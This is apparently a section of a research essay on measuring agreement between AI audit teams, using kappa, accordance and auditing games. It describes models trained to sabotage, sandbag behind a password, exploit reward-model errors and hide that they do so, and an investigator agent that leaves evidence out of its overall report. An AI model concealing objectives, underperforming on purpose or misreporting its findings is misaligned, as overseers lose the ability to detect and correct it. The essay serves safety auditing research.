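Vach and Gerke also warn against describing AC1 with the verbal scales that researchers use for kappa. *TGx-DDI (toxicogenomic DNA damage-inducing) biomarker validation*, a trial of a laboratory test for DNA damage, applied one such scale to kappa, AC1 and a third statistic, which for yes-or-no verdicts equals twice the raw agreement minus one. On that scale, the teams in the sparse set would have "poor" agreement by kappa and "good" agreement by AC1.

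In audits, where flags are rare and matter most, AC1 hides the problem more than it solves it. Kappa is the safer summary, though it is hard to interpret alone. Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by publishing the four counts, *a* to *d*, from which readers can calculate every statistic in this section.

### How many models a study needs

Twenty models are too few to pin down any of these numbers. A rough standard error for kappa is

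$$SE(\kappa)\approx\frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

For the balanced set, the standard error is 0.19, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.88. The study therefore can't distinguish teams that barely agree from teams that nearly always do. With the same pattern of verdicts on 56 models, the number in AuditBench, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.23. Reducing it to ±0.1 would require nearly 290 models.

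The rough formula treats chance agreement as known exactly. A fuller formula, which Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969 and Gwet reproduces, gives the same interval for the balanced set. For the sparse set, it gives an interval of −0.36 to 0.63, which is so wide that it provides almost no information. Only six of the 20 models in the sparse set received a flag from anyone.

Even the fuller formula underestimates kappa's variance in small, lopsided samples. In Gwet's simulations with 20 cases, of which 95% had the trait on average, the true variance was about 0.15, while the formula's average estimate was about 0.03. A confidence interval based on that estimate would be less than half as wide as it should be.

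AuditBench's 56 models would give less information about agreement than 56 independent targets, because they share 14 hidden behaviours, and a team that can't recognise a behaviour in one model will probably miss it in the others. Resampling whole behaviours instead of single models would give a fairer confidence interval. AuditBench also has no benign models, so anyone using it to measure agreement on yes-or-no verdicts would need to add some.

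### Kappa between AI auditors

*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) measured kappa between pairs of AI auditors. The auditors were five models that can process both images and text. Each saw an instruction given to a computer-use agent, an AI system that carries out desktop tasks by clicking and typing, and a screenshot of the final state, then judged whether the agent had completed the task. The auditors did not examine any model's internals, so the results illustrate the method but do not estimate how well interpretability teams would agree.

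Across the ten pairs of auditors and three sets of tasks, kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. The pair that agreed most on Mac tasks was GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by 2026, whose kappa was 0.76 on those tasks and 0.66 on Windows tasks. Sumyk and Kosovan attribute such drops to harder and more ambiguous tasks, because a screenshot may not show everything that has changed on the computer. They suggest treating disagreement as a sign that a task needs more evidence.

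That explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report raw agreement or how often each auditor answered "done". Some of the drop could be due to the prevalence effect. The paper also gives no intervals for its kappas.

On the Windows tasks, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time and Claude 75%. If their errors were independent and equally common on finished and unfinished tasks, their kappa on an even mix of the two kinds of task would be only about 0.21. They probably make many of the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

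### When there is only one model

A developer preparing to release a model usually wants to know whether two teams agree about that one model. Kappa doesn't help, because for a single model it is always either 0 or undefined. If both teams flag the model, or neither does, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 1, and kappa is zero divided by zero. If only one team flags it, both quantities are 0, and so is kappa.

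Repeating the audit many times doesn't solve this. For *r* runs on a single model, Fleiss' kappa is always −1/(*r* − 1) unless the runs are unanimous, in which case it is undefined. On the AuditBench model that opposes AI regulation, the SAE tool succeeded in 8 of 16 runs and activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16, but Fleiss' kappa is −0.07 for both.

Kappa measures whether two auditors' verdicts vary together from one model to the next, which can't be observed with a single model. A set of only implanted models has a similar problem. If all the targets are equally hard to find and the auditors miss at random, their kappa will be close to 0 however skilled they are.

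Raw agreement still means something for one model. If two independent runs on an implanted model have hit rates *p* and *q*, they are expected to give the same verdict with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

The first term covers runs that both find the behaviour, and the second covers runs that both miss it. Two runs with activation oracles, at a hit rate of 14 in 16, should agree 78% of the time. A run with the SAE tool, at a hit rate of one half, should agree with any other run 50% of the time, whatever the other run's hit rate. Two runs with the black-box tool, at 15 in 16, should agree 88% of the time. Two runs with no extra tool, at 1 in 16, should also agree 88% of the time, because they usually both miss the behaviour. A study of models with implanted behaviours should therefore report hit rates next to raw agreement.

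The formula also counts any two failed runs as agreeing. That is correct for yes-or-no verdicts, but if every failed run names a different wrong behaviour, agreement falls to *pq*.

### Accordance and concordance

Raw agreement on a single model doesn't separate lasting differences between teams from variation in each team's own repeat audits. Food laboratories faced the same problem with tests that report only whether a bacterium is present. Langton, Chevennement and colleagues (2002) introduced two measures for such tests in *Analysing collaborative trials for qualitative microbiological methods*. Accordance, which corresponds to repeatability, is the probability that two results on identical material from the same laboratory match. Concordance, which corresponds to reproducibility, is the same probability for results from different laboratories.

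ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) gives the formulas. If each team audits the model *m* times and team *i* flags it *x<sub>i</sub>* times, that team's accordance is

$$A_i=\frac{x_i(x_i-1)+(m-x_i)(m-x_i-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

and the study's accordance *A* is the average over teams. When every team does the same number of runs, ISO's formula for the concordance *C* amounts to working out *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) for each pair of teams, from their observed flagging rates, and taking the average.

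In one of ISO's examples, ten laboratories each tested a sample for *Listeria* five times. Eight detected it every time, and the other two detected it three times. Accordance is 1 for each of the eight and 0.40 for each of the other two, so the average is 0.88. Concordance is 0.85.

Accordance and concordance contain the same information as the variances that laboratories use for continuous measurements. Accordance equals one minus twice the repeatability variance, and concordance equals one minus twice the reproducibility variance. For the *Listeria* data, *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions* (Takeshita and Suzuki, 2020) reports a repeatability variance of 0.060 and a reproducibility variance of 0.076, which give an accordance of 0.88 and a concordance of 0.85.

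Both measures depend heavily on how often the test detects its target, so ISO advises against using the gap between them as the size of the difference between laboratories. Langton and colleagues' alternative is the concordance odds ratio:

$$COR=\frac{A(1-C)}{C(1-A)}$$

The statistic is 1 when results from different laboratories agree as often as repeat results from the same laboratory, and larger when they agree less often. For *Listeria* it is 1.3.

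It is hard to tell whether such a ratio reflects more than chance, because different tests can disagree. A test on the *Listeria* laboratories' actual counts finds a difference between them (p = 0.04), while ISO's test of the odds ratio does not (p = 0.34). In another example, five laboratories did three runs each and detected a skin-sensitising chemical in 3, 3, 1, 3 and 3 of them. For these data, the test on counts finds no difference (p = 0.14), while the test of the odds ratio does (p = 0.01). One likely cause is that the odds-ratio test fills its table with 100 imaginary pairs of each kind, regardless of how many runs took place. Audit studies would do better to test the actual counts. They would also need more than three runs per team, since Takeshita and Suzuki's own method could not establish a difference on the skin-test data either.

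Accordance can be much higher than concordance. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* (Chabirand, Loiseau and colleagues, 2017) compared DNA tests for a grapevine disease. Five laboratories, all of which had performed well in a first round, tested 15 infected samples five times each. One of the tests detected the disease in only 32% of attempts. Its accordance was 92.5% and its concordance was 52.1%, with an odds ratio of 11.4. On one sample, every laboratory got the same result all five times, but three laboratories got one answer and two got the other, a disagreement that repeated testing in a single laboratory could not have revealed.

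Chabirand and colleagues calculated accordance slightly differently, by adding the squares of the shares of positive and negative results. In effect, this counts each result as agreeing with itself, which raises accordance when there are few runs. Three detections in five runs give 0.52 by their formula and 0.40 by ISO's. With ISO's formula, the accordance of that grapevine test would be about 91%.

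In the same study, the researchers did the first-round calculations twice, first counting every undecided laboratory result as right and then counting every one as wrong. For one test, the share of uninfected samples correctly identified was 95% on the first assumption and 84% on the second. Audit teams could similarly count "we could not tell" first as agreement and then as disagreement, and report the range.

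Suppose three teams each audit one model five times, and 10 of the 15 runs flag it. Across all pairs of runs, 52% agree, regardless of which teams raised the flags. If two teams flag the model every time and the third never does, accordance (agreement between runs by the same team) is 1 and concordance (agreement between runs by different teams) is 0.33. All the disagreement is between teams, so the developer should ask what the third team does differently. If the teams flag it three, three and four times, accordance is 0.47 and concordance is 0.55. No team reliably reproduces its own verdict, so each needs a more reliable procedure before it is worth comparing their methods.

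The AuditBench runs on the model that opposes AI regulation fall between these cases. Treating the SAE, activation oracles and the black-box tool as separate teams gives an accordance of 0.70 and a concordance of 0.61, an odds ratio of 1.5. The choice of tool affects agreement, but much of the disagreement would remain if everyone used the same one.

Estimating accordance requires repeated runs, which are easy to get from investigator agents. For human auditors, an organisation would have to assign two separate groups of its own staff to the same model. The resulting estimate would reflect differences between the groups as well as chance, so it would probably understate how consistent either group is.

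## Blind auditing games and how often auditors reach the same answer

Most published auditing games are designed to test whether auditors can detect an implanted objective, not whether different teams agree. Several games had only one team. Some results still allow a rough estimate of agreement.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate the same model, which exploits systematic errors in reward models and hides that it does so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later built a copy and described the original training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). The original training began with synthetic documents about 52 supposed errors, such as reward models giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Marks and colleagues then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the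 model exploit the errors and conceal its objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues report in the AuditBench paper that three of the four teams found the objective. Three of the six pairs therefore agree, so raw agreement is 50%.

That figure is very uncertain. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes in four attempts would give a 95% interval for that chance of 19% to 99%. Across that range, the expected agreement between two teams runs from 50% to 99%. The figure also covers only whether a team found the objective. Models trained this way write numbers with unnecessary decimal places and recommend films unprompted. One team could report the decimals and another the films, and both could miss the objective that connects them.

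This result alone doesn't show why the fourth team failed. Each team audited one model once, so less access to the model, a missing tool, less skill or bad luck would explain the failure equally well. Separating these causes would take several models. With four models and four levels of access, for instance, each of the four teams could audit every model, using a different level each time, and the organisers could rotate the levels so that each model was also audited once at each level. Those sixteen audits would give separate averages for teams, access levels and models, as long as no team was especially good with one kind of access.

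There are some hints that tools mattered. When Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. Marks and colleagues had also trained their SAE on the target's own data, including the synthetic documents, which an outside team might not have had.

The copy shows how much an audit's results can depend on the exact model being audited. In the original game, auditors could ask the model to continue a text about the strange behaviour of "the assistant", and 11.4% of its continuations revealed something about the reward-model errors. A team that drew 20 such samples would have had a 91% chance of seeing at least one clue. On the copy, which has a different base model and somewhat different training, the same technique revealed almost nothing. Two teams using it would therefore usually agree on each model, since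 both would see a clue in the original and neither would see one in the copy.

An SAE trained on the copy's base model had a feature that was active when the copy exploited reward-model errors, but also on chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game on the copy and say they are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

### A human and an agent on the same five models

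In the saboteur audit of January 2026, a human auditor and an AI agent examined the same models, so their results can be compared. Treutlein and colleagues started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had internal knowledge of Anthropic. They made three saboteurs by training it on the work of a model instructed to sabotage the company. The training data for two of them came from instructions to sabotage subtly, and the data for the third came from instructions to do as much damage as possible. None of the three was trained to hide its behaviour from auditors. The other two models were benign.

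An automated agent, Anthropic's internal version of Petri, then tested all five models. In Petri, one model invents scenarios for a target model and another scores the resulting transcripts. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 different starting instructions. A researcher, Samuel Bowman, had two hours to read the results and decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

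Working alone, the agent reported only the most destructive saboteur. It almost always recorded the other two saboteurs' sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but left this out of its overall report. These two saboteurs' average scores were also no worse than those of the benign models, which misbehaved in many smaller ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had rated as bizarre.

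Unlike Bowman, the agent did not give a verdict on each model. If its report counts as flagging only the one saboteur, the two agree on that saboteur and both benign models, or three of the five models. Positive agreement is 0.50 and Cohen's kappa is 0.29, but five models are far too few to give either number much weight.

A different rule for reading the agent's scores would give the same raw agreement but the opposite mistakes. If the agent had flagged every model that scored worse than the production version of Sonnet 4.5, it would have flagged all five, agreeing with Bowman on the three saboteurs and disagreeing on the two benign models.

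Bowman was reading the agent's transcripts, so the two audits were not independent. Comparing them can show how differently two readers treat the same evidence, but not whether two auditors would collect it. At least one striking piece of evidence never came up during the game. When researchers gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors.

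In this behavioural audit, Bowman and the agent examined what the models wrote and did, including their written reasoning, but not their activations or features. The audit therefore gives only indirect evidence about how well interpretability teams would agree.

### The sandbagging game

The sandbagging game at the UK AI Security Institute allowed auditors to use a model's internals. Taylor and colleagues split their researchers into a red team, which built the target models, and a blue team, which audited them, with three or four people on each. Unlike the 2025 game, this one included benign models that the red team could design to attract false accusations.

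The red team trained each of the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much weaker model unless its input contained a password. With the password, the red team could prove that a model was able to do better than it usually did. The imitation made the sandbagging hard to detect, because the wrong answers looked like a weak model's genuine mistakes.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them, and classified one of the five correctly. It recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

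The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that, of the ten methods, reading transcripts and trying special prompts mostly failed. Linear probes did better, but the red team had given some models behaviours that set off false alarms. Training a model on a single correct answer to the test worked best. It restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time, but it also improved some benign models, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

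The choice of method and the time limit both affected the verdicts. According to Taylor and colleagues, relying on the probes would have somewhat improved the blue team's predictions in the first phase, but the team did not trust them enough to do so. The team also ran out of time to train the benign model Yew at all, or to train Oak on the security challenges where Oak was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have corrected both verdicts. No second team audited the models, but one that trusted probes more or had another week might well have reported something different. The researchers say that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

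### An agent that can repeat the game

Agents can provide the repeated runs that these human games lack. In 2025, Anthropic built an investigator agent and gave it the same game that the four human teams had played. The agent could chat with the target model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs.

The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The two versions compare as follows under the formula for raw agreement on a single model.

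| Auditors | Agree on whether they found it | Both find it |
|---|---|---|
| Two single runs | 77% | 2% |
| Two pooled audits | 51% | 18% |

Single runs of the better version of the auditing agent agree with each other less often than runs of the worse version. When two runs agree, it is usually because both fail, so anyone who judged the agent by raw agreement would prefer the worse version.

The 42% also suggests that the outer loop overlooked correct findings. If each run has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four independent runs will succeed 43% of the time. An outer loop that always recognised the right answer would therefore need only four runs to do as well as Anthropic's loop did with many. Similarly, the agent in the saboteur audit left evidence from its own notes out of its overall report.

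The agent would often disagree with human teams on this game. If a human team succeeds 75% of the time, as in the 2025 result, it would agree with a single agent run about 32% of the time and with a pooled audit about 46% of the time. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so the agent's success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

### AuditBench's design and results

All of those runs investigated the same target. AuditBench has 56 targets, because Sheshadri and colleagues built four versions of a model for each of 14 behaviours. They trained two versions on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and the other two on 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which a fictional model had shown it.

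The researchers then trained every model not to confess. In each pair, one model learned by imitating answers that revealed nothing. The other learned through KTO, a method that also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. The investigator agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

The agent identified the implanted behaviour in 35.5% of runs in the default setting, where it could only chat with the target. The most successful tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and run them all on the target.

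| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (default) | 35.5% |
| Many plain-text passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many contexts in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools did much worse. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target, so the SAE's success on the model that opposes AI regulation was an exception. The five white-box tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and then by imitation, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and then by imitation. On models with KTO training, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat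 alone.

In AuditBench, every agent with an SAE could also chat with the target, and the SAE usually added little. If researchers used AuditBench to study whether interpretability teams agree, any agreement between two of these agents would therefore mostly reflect what they learned from chatting.

Difficulty also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then by imitation, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the harder group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

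The first version of the KTO models also had an unplanned quirk. After finishing an answer, they sometimes wrote a made-up reply from the user. An automated check found this in 20.3% of the transcripts it sampled, nearly always in those from KTO models. A mistake in the training data caused the quirk, and the researchers corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. Like Llama's original quirks, this one was not in the answer key, so reporting it would have counted as a miss.

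### Agreement estimated from AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues report enough counts to estimate agreement for two behaviours, though they did not set out to measure it. Models with the Animal Welfare behaviour care strongly about animals and withhold information from users who might harm them. Across the four versions, the agent identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 37 of 64 with Petri transcripts. Models with the Defer To Users behaviour agree with users who are wrong. The agent identified this behaviour in 17 runs with chat alone and in 41 with Petri transcripts.

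The table applies the agreement formula to these success rates.

| Behaviour | Pair of runs | Agree | Both find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare | Default and default | 88% | 88% |
| Animal Welfare | Default and Petri | 57% | 54% |
| Animal Welfare | Petri and Petri | 51% | 33% |
| Defer To Users | Default and default | 61% | 7% |
| Defer To Users | Default and Petri | 43% | 17% |
| Defer To Users | Petri and Petri | 54% | 41% |

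Two default runs on Defer To Users agree 61% of the time, mostly because both miss the behaviour. A default run and a Petri run agree on it less than half the time, which happens whenever one auditor usually finds a behaviour and the other usually misses it. On both behaviours, the concordance odds ratio between the two settings is about 1.7, so changing the tool noticeably reduces agreement.

Part of the reason is that Petri changed how the agent worked. Runs that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as default runs. Half of the Petri runs used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that default runs almost never raised. Although all the Petri runs on a given target had the same 50 summaries available, two runs agreed only slightly more than half the time.

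These estimates are rough because each count of 64 pools four target models, which differ in the kinds of training that make a model easy or hard to audit. For two runs with the same tools, pooling can only make agreement look too low. Suppose that 16 of the 17 default successes on Defer To Users came from one model and the last came from another. Two default runs on the same model would then agree 97% of the time on average, compared with the pooled estimate of 61%.

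When runs use different tools, pooling can give a figure that is too high or too low. The true average for a default run and a Petri run on Defer To Users could be from about 11% to 63%, depending on whether both settings succeed on the same models. The AuditBench paper plots success rates for every target model, so a proper calculation is possible.

If each failed run named a different wrong behaviour, only the last column of the table would count as agreement. Neither setting uses a model's internals, so the table shows the effect of changing black-box evidence, not of changing an SAE.

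These figures may also not carry over well to other models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with behaviours implanted through training on medical questions and found that measures meant to capture a model's realism correlate with how well auditing works on it, though it did not show causation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours in auditing games would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally. Agreement might change for the same reasons. Two teams could easily agree about a model whose narrow training left obvious traces but disagree about one whose problem developed gradually.

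### Whether agents are fair stand-ins for people

Studies use agents partly because human auditors are scarce and can't replay a game once they know the answer. In the sandbagging game, the results stayed secret between phases, but the auditors remembered their earlier reasoning. People also vary in skill, and Anthropic says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results.

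The working hours in these games show why. The sandbagging team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours per model. In the balanced example of the previous section, measuring kappa to within ±0.1 would take nearly 290 models. At that pace, two teams would need about 28,000 person-hours, or roughly 14 years of one person's full-time work. At Bowman's pace of 24 minutes per model, two auditors would need only about 230 hours. But Bowman could work that fast only because an agent had already produced the transcripts.

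Agents are cheap enough to repeat an audit thousands of times, but they don't always fail the way people do. The AuditBench agent had far less time to think than a human team, and it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger agent would probably find more, but the pooled audits show that it would not necessarily reach the same answer more often when repeating an audit.

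Agents can also be very sensitive to their instructions, and audit results can depend on which model is the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on tasks that were impossible to complete properly. Three judge models scored each transcript from 1 to 10. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the two target models averaged 4.8 and 3.9. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same targets scored close to the minimum. An organisation would therefore have reported either some reward hacking in both targets or almost none, depending on which auditor it used.

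Small changes to the auditor's material had equally large effects. When the researchers gave the Grok auditor an unrelated codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, the two average scores fell to 1.3 and 1.8. When they gave the auditors records of the target's behavior on a related benchmark, scores rose for every combination of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

Those records came with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. In a further experiment, the abstract alone produced most of the increase, so one paragraph of background could change what the audit found. But the researchers found no consistent change for sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, and when they framed the test differently, the records did not raise reward-hacking scores.

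The judges were a smaller source of variation. Krippendorff's alpha for their scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across the three behaviours, which Slater and colleagues call moderate agreement. The study averaged the scores of three judges from different developers. An audit with only one judge would reflect that judge's idiosyncrasies as well as the auditor's.

Human auditors may be as easy as agents to influence with a paragraph of background, but none of these studies tested that. For now, agents are a reasonable way to compare tools, because researchers can test every tool with the same agent, instructions and targets. Agent results are much less reliable for predicting how often two human teams would agree. Two organisations that both use agents should at least publish the full instructions and background material they supplied, since either could reverse a verdict.

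## When agreement is evidence that a verdict is right

Most developers would worry more about two reports of a hidden objective than about one. The classic argument for this reaction is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time.

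For audits, the argument holds only if each team does better than chance, the teams make their errors independently, and the audited model resembles the models on which researchers measured the teams' error rates. An agreement rate can't establish any of these conditions. Regulators of medical tests face the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect old one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that two tests can agree well even if both are bad at detecting the disease and at clearing healthy people.

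### Doing better than chance

On yes-or-no verdicts, a team does better than chance if its hit rate is higher than its false-alarm rate. Expertise doesn't guarantee this. In the first round of the sandbagging game, at a threshold of 50%, the team flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models. Taken at face value, those rates make a flag mild evidence that a model is benign. However, some of the benign models were decoys, and five models is a small sample.

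A perfect score on only a few models is also limited evidence of accuracy. Bowman caught all three saboteurs and cleared both benign models, but the 95% intervals include hit rates as low as 29% and false-alarm rates as high as 84%. A team would have to clear 29 benign models without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 10%.

Those benign models also need to be hard to tell apart from the saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's production models. The FDA describes the same problem, called spectrum bias, in studies that include only very healthy and very sick people. Leaving out the cases in between makes a test look better than it will be in use.

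### Why better auditors can agree less

Anthropic's pooled audits succeeded more often than single runs of its investigator agent (42% against 13%) but agreed with each other less (51% against 77%), because two single runs usually both miss the objective. For two independent auditors with the same hit rate, agreement falls as the hit rate increases to 50% and rises after that. An agreement rate of 77% could therefore mean a hit rate of either 13% or 87%.

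Agreement can fall even further when only one team improves. Suppose two teams both start with a hit rate of 13%, and one improves to 80%. Their agreement drops from 77% to 28%, because the better team now finds objectives that the other still misses. The FDA points out that a new medical test will agree poorly with the old one whether the new test is better or worse, and that no statistical method can tell which from the two sets of results alone.

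For this reason, the FDA discourages companies from reporting overall agreement by itself. Audit studies should likewise publish hit rates and false-alarm rates next to any agreement rate. The false-alarm rate can only be measured on benign models.

### How much a second verdict adds

Suppose 5% of the models a developer submits have a hidden objective, and every audit team has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have a hidden objective and 950 don't. One team flags 40 of the 50 and 95 of the 950. Of its 135 flags, 40 are correct, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of having a hidden objective.

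A second, independent team then audits the 135 flagged models. It flags 32 of the 40 with an objective and about 9.5 of the 95 without one, which raises the probability that a flagged model has an objective from 30% to 77%. If the second team instead repeats all of the first team's errors, it flags the same 135 models and the probability stays at 30%.

| Verdicts from independent teams | Probability of a hidden objective |
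|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| One flag | 30% |
| Two flags | 77% |
| One flag, one clean | 9% |
| One clean | 1.2% |
| Two clean | 0.3% |

The same is true of clean verdicts. The first team clears 865 of the 1,000 models, including 10 that have a hidden objective. A second, independent team would clear only 2 of those 10. A second team that shared the first team's errors would clear all 10, so the developer would release five times as many models with hidden objectives, each still with two clean reports.

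After a split verdict the probability is 9%, higher than before the audits. At these rates a flag is stronger evidence than a clean verdict, so the two don't cancel out.

The results depend heavily on the 5% base rate, and nobody knows the right figure for frontier models. Two independent flags give a 39% chance that the verdict is right if the base rate is 1%, and a 94% chance if it is 20%.

### How often errors are shared

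Teams usually fall somewhere between complete independence and complete copying. A correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, expresses how far. If both teams have a hit rate *h* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the chances that both flag an implanted model and that both flag a benign one are

$$h^2+\rho h(1-h) \quad\text{and}\quad f^2+\rho f(1-f)$$

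Nobody seems to have measured ρ for audit teams, but two studies of AI judges give an idea of its size. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

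When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{eff}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and ρ̄ is their average correlation. Nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

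More accurate judges may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models. The correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right on 91–93% of the same kind of item. These three models come from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

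The next table puts those correlations into the example of the 1,000 models.

| Correlation between two teams' errors | After two flags | After two clean verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 77% | 0.3% |
| 0.21 (small open-weight judges) | 55% | 0.5% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's nine judges) | 45% | 0.6% |
| 0.56 (three frontier judges) | 39% | 0.8% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 30% | 1.2% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the second flag adds 9 percentage points instead of 47. Judging short texts is much simpler than auditing a model, so real teams could share fewer errors than this, or more if they use the same tools.

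### Where shared errors come from

Otherwise independent teams can make the same errors because some objectives are harder to find. Passonneau and Carpenter describe this among human annotators in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014). In a project to mark names in text, several annotators overlooked the same hard names, which raised their agreement on wrong answers. AuditBench results allow a rough estimate of the same effect. Using chat alone, the agent nearly always found the Animal Welfare behaviour but usually missed the Defer To Users behaviour. Averaged over the two behaviours, two runs on the same behaviour would both miss it 27% of the time, compared with 16% if every run had the average hit rate. This gives an error correlation of about 0.47. These two behaviours differ unusually widely in difficulty, so the correlation across all 14 could well be lower.

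Shared tools can also lead teams to the same mistake. If two teams use the same dictionary and it has no feature for the objective, neither can use it to find the objective. If a feature for flattery is labelled "polite greetings", both teams will probably pass over it. AuditBench's SAE was made for the original Llama model, so any behaviour that later training created may have had no feature of its own.

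A tool can also lead every team that uses it to the same wrong answer. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered target models towards honesty, the models often reported misalignment they did not have, and agents pursued these false leads. Shared false leads matter most for verdicts that describe an objective. Matching descriptions would otherwise be strong evidence, because there are many ways to be wrong and two teams are unlikely to give the same wrong description by accident. Suppose a third of all failed runs report the same false lead and the other failures are all different. Two matching descriptions are then right 83% of the time at a hit rate of 42%, but only 17% of the time at a hit rate of 13%.

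Two teams that use the same investigator agent face similar problems, since copies with the same instructions and tools may well fixate on the same early hypothesis. Choosing agents from different companies only partly avoids this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models shared more errors if they came from the same developer, had the same underlying architecture or were more accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two audit teams might unknowingly depend on models as closely related as these.

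Hossain and colleagues found much more independence between strong and weak judges. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three best judges. Adding a weaker second team may therefore not improve the final verdict, even if that team makes different mistakes.

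Teams can agree on the right answer because hints about it leaked to them. Anthropic developed and tested its agent on the same game, and Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the AuditBench targets, including the model that opposes AI regulation, on which the SAE tool did so well. Human auditors might hear about the answer from colleagues, and an investigator agent's training data might include a description of a published game. Agreement between auditors who already know the answer is not evidence that they would find an unfamiliar objective or agree on one.

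### Giving every team the same dictionary

Giving every team the same reference dictionary would make audits easier to compare. It would remove disagreement caused by seeds, which has nothing to do with the target model, so any remaining disagreement would come from how teams choose prompts, interpret features and test hypotheses. Teams also wouldn't need to train their own dictionaries, and one team's correction to a label would help all the others.

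Teams that share a dictionary lose an independent check. In a made-up example, a dictionary has a usable feature for the hidden objective 80% of the time, and a team finds the objective 90% of the time with that feature and never without it. Each team then finds the objective 72% of the time, whether or not the teams share a dictionary.

| | Separate dictionaries | One shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|
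| Teams agree on whether they found it | 60% | 86% |
| Both teams miss it | 8% | 21% |
| At least one team finds it | 92% | 79% |

Sharing the dictionary raises agreement by 26 percentage points but also nearly triples the chance that both teams miss the objective, so higher agreement alone is not evidence that the audits improved.

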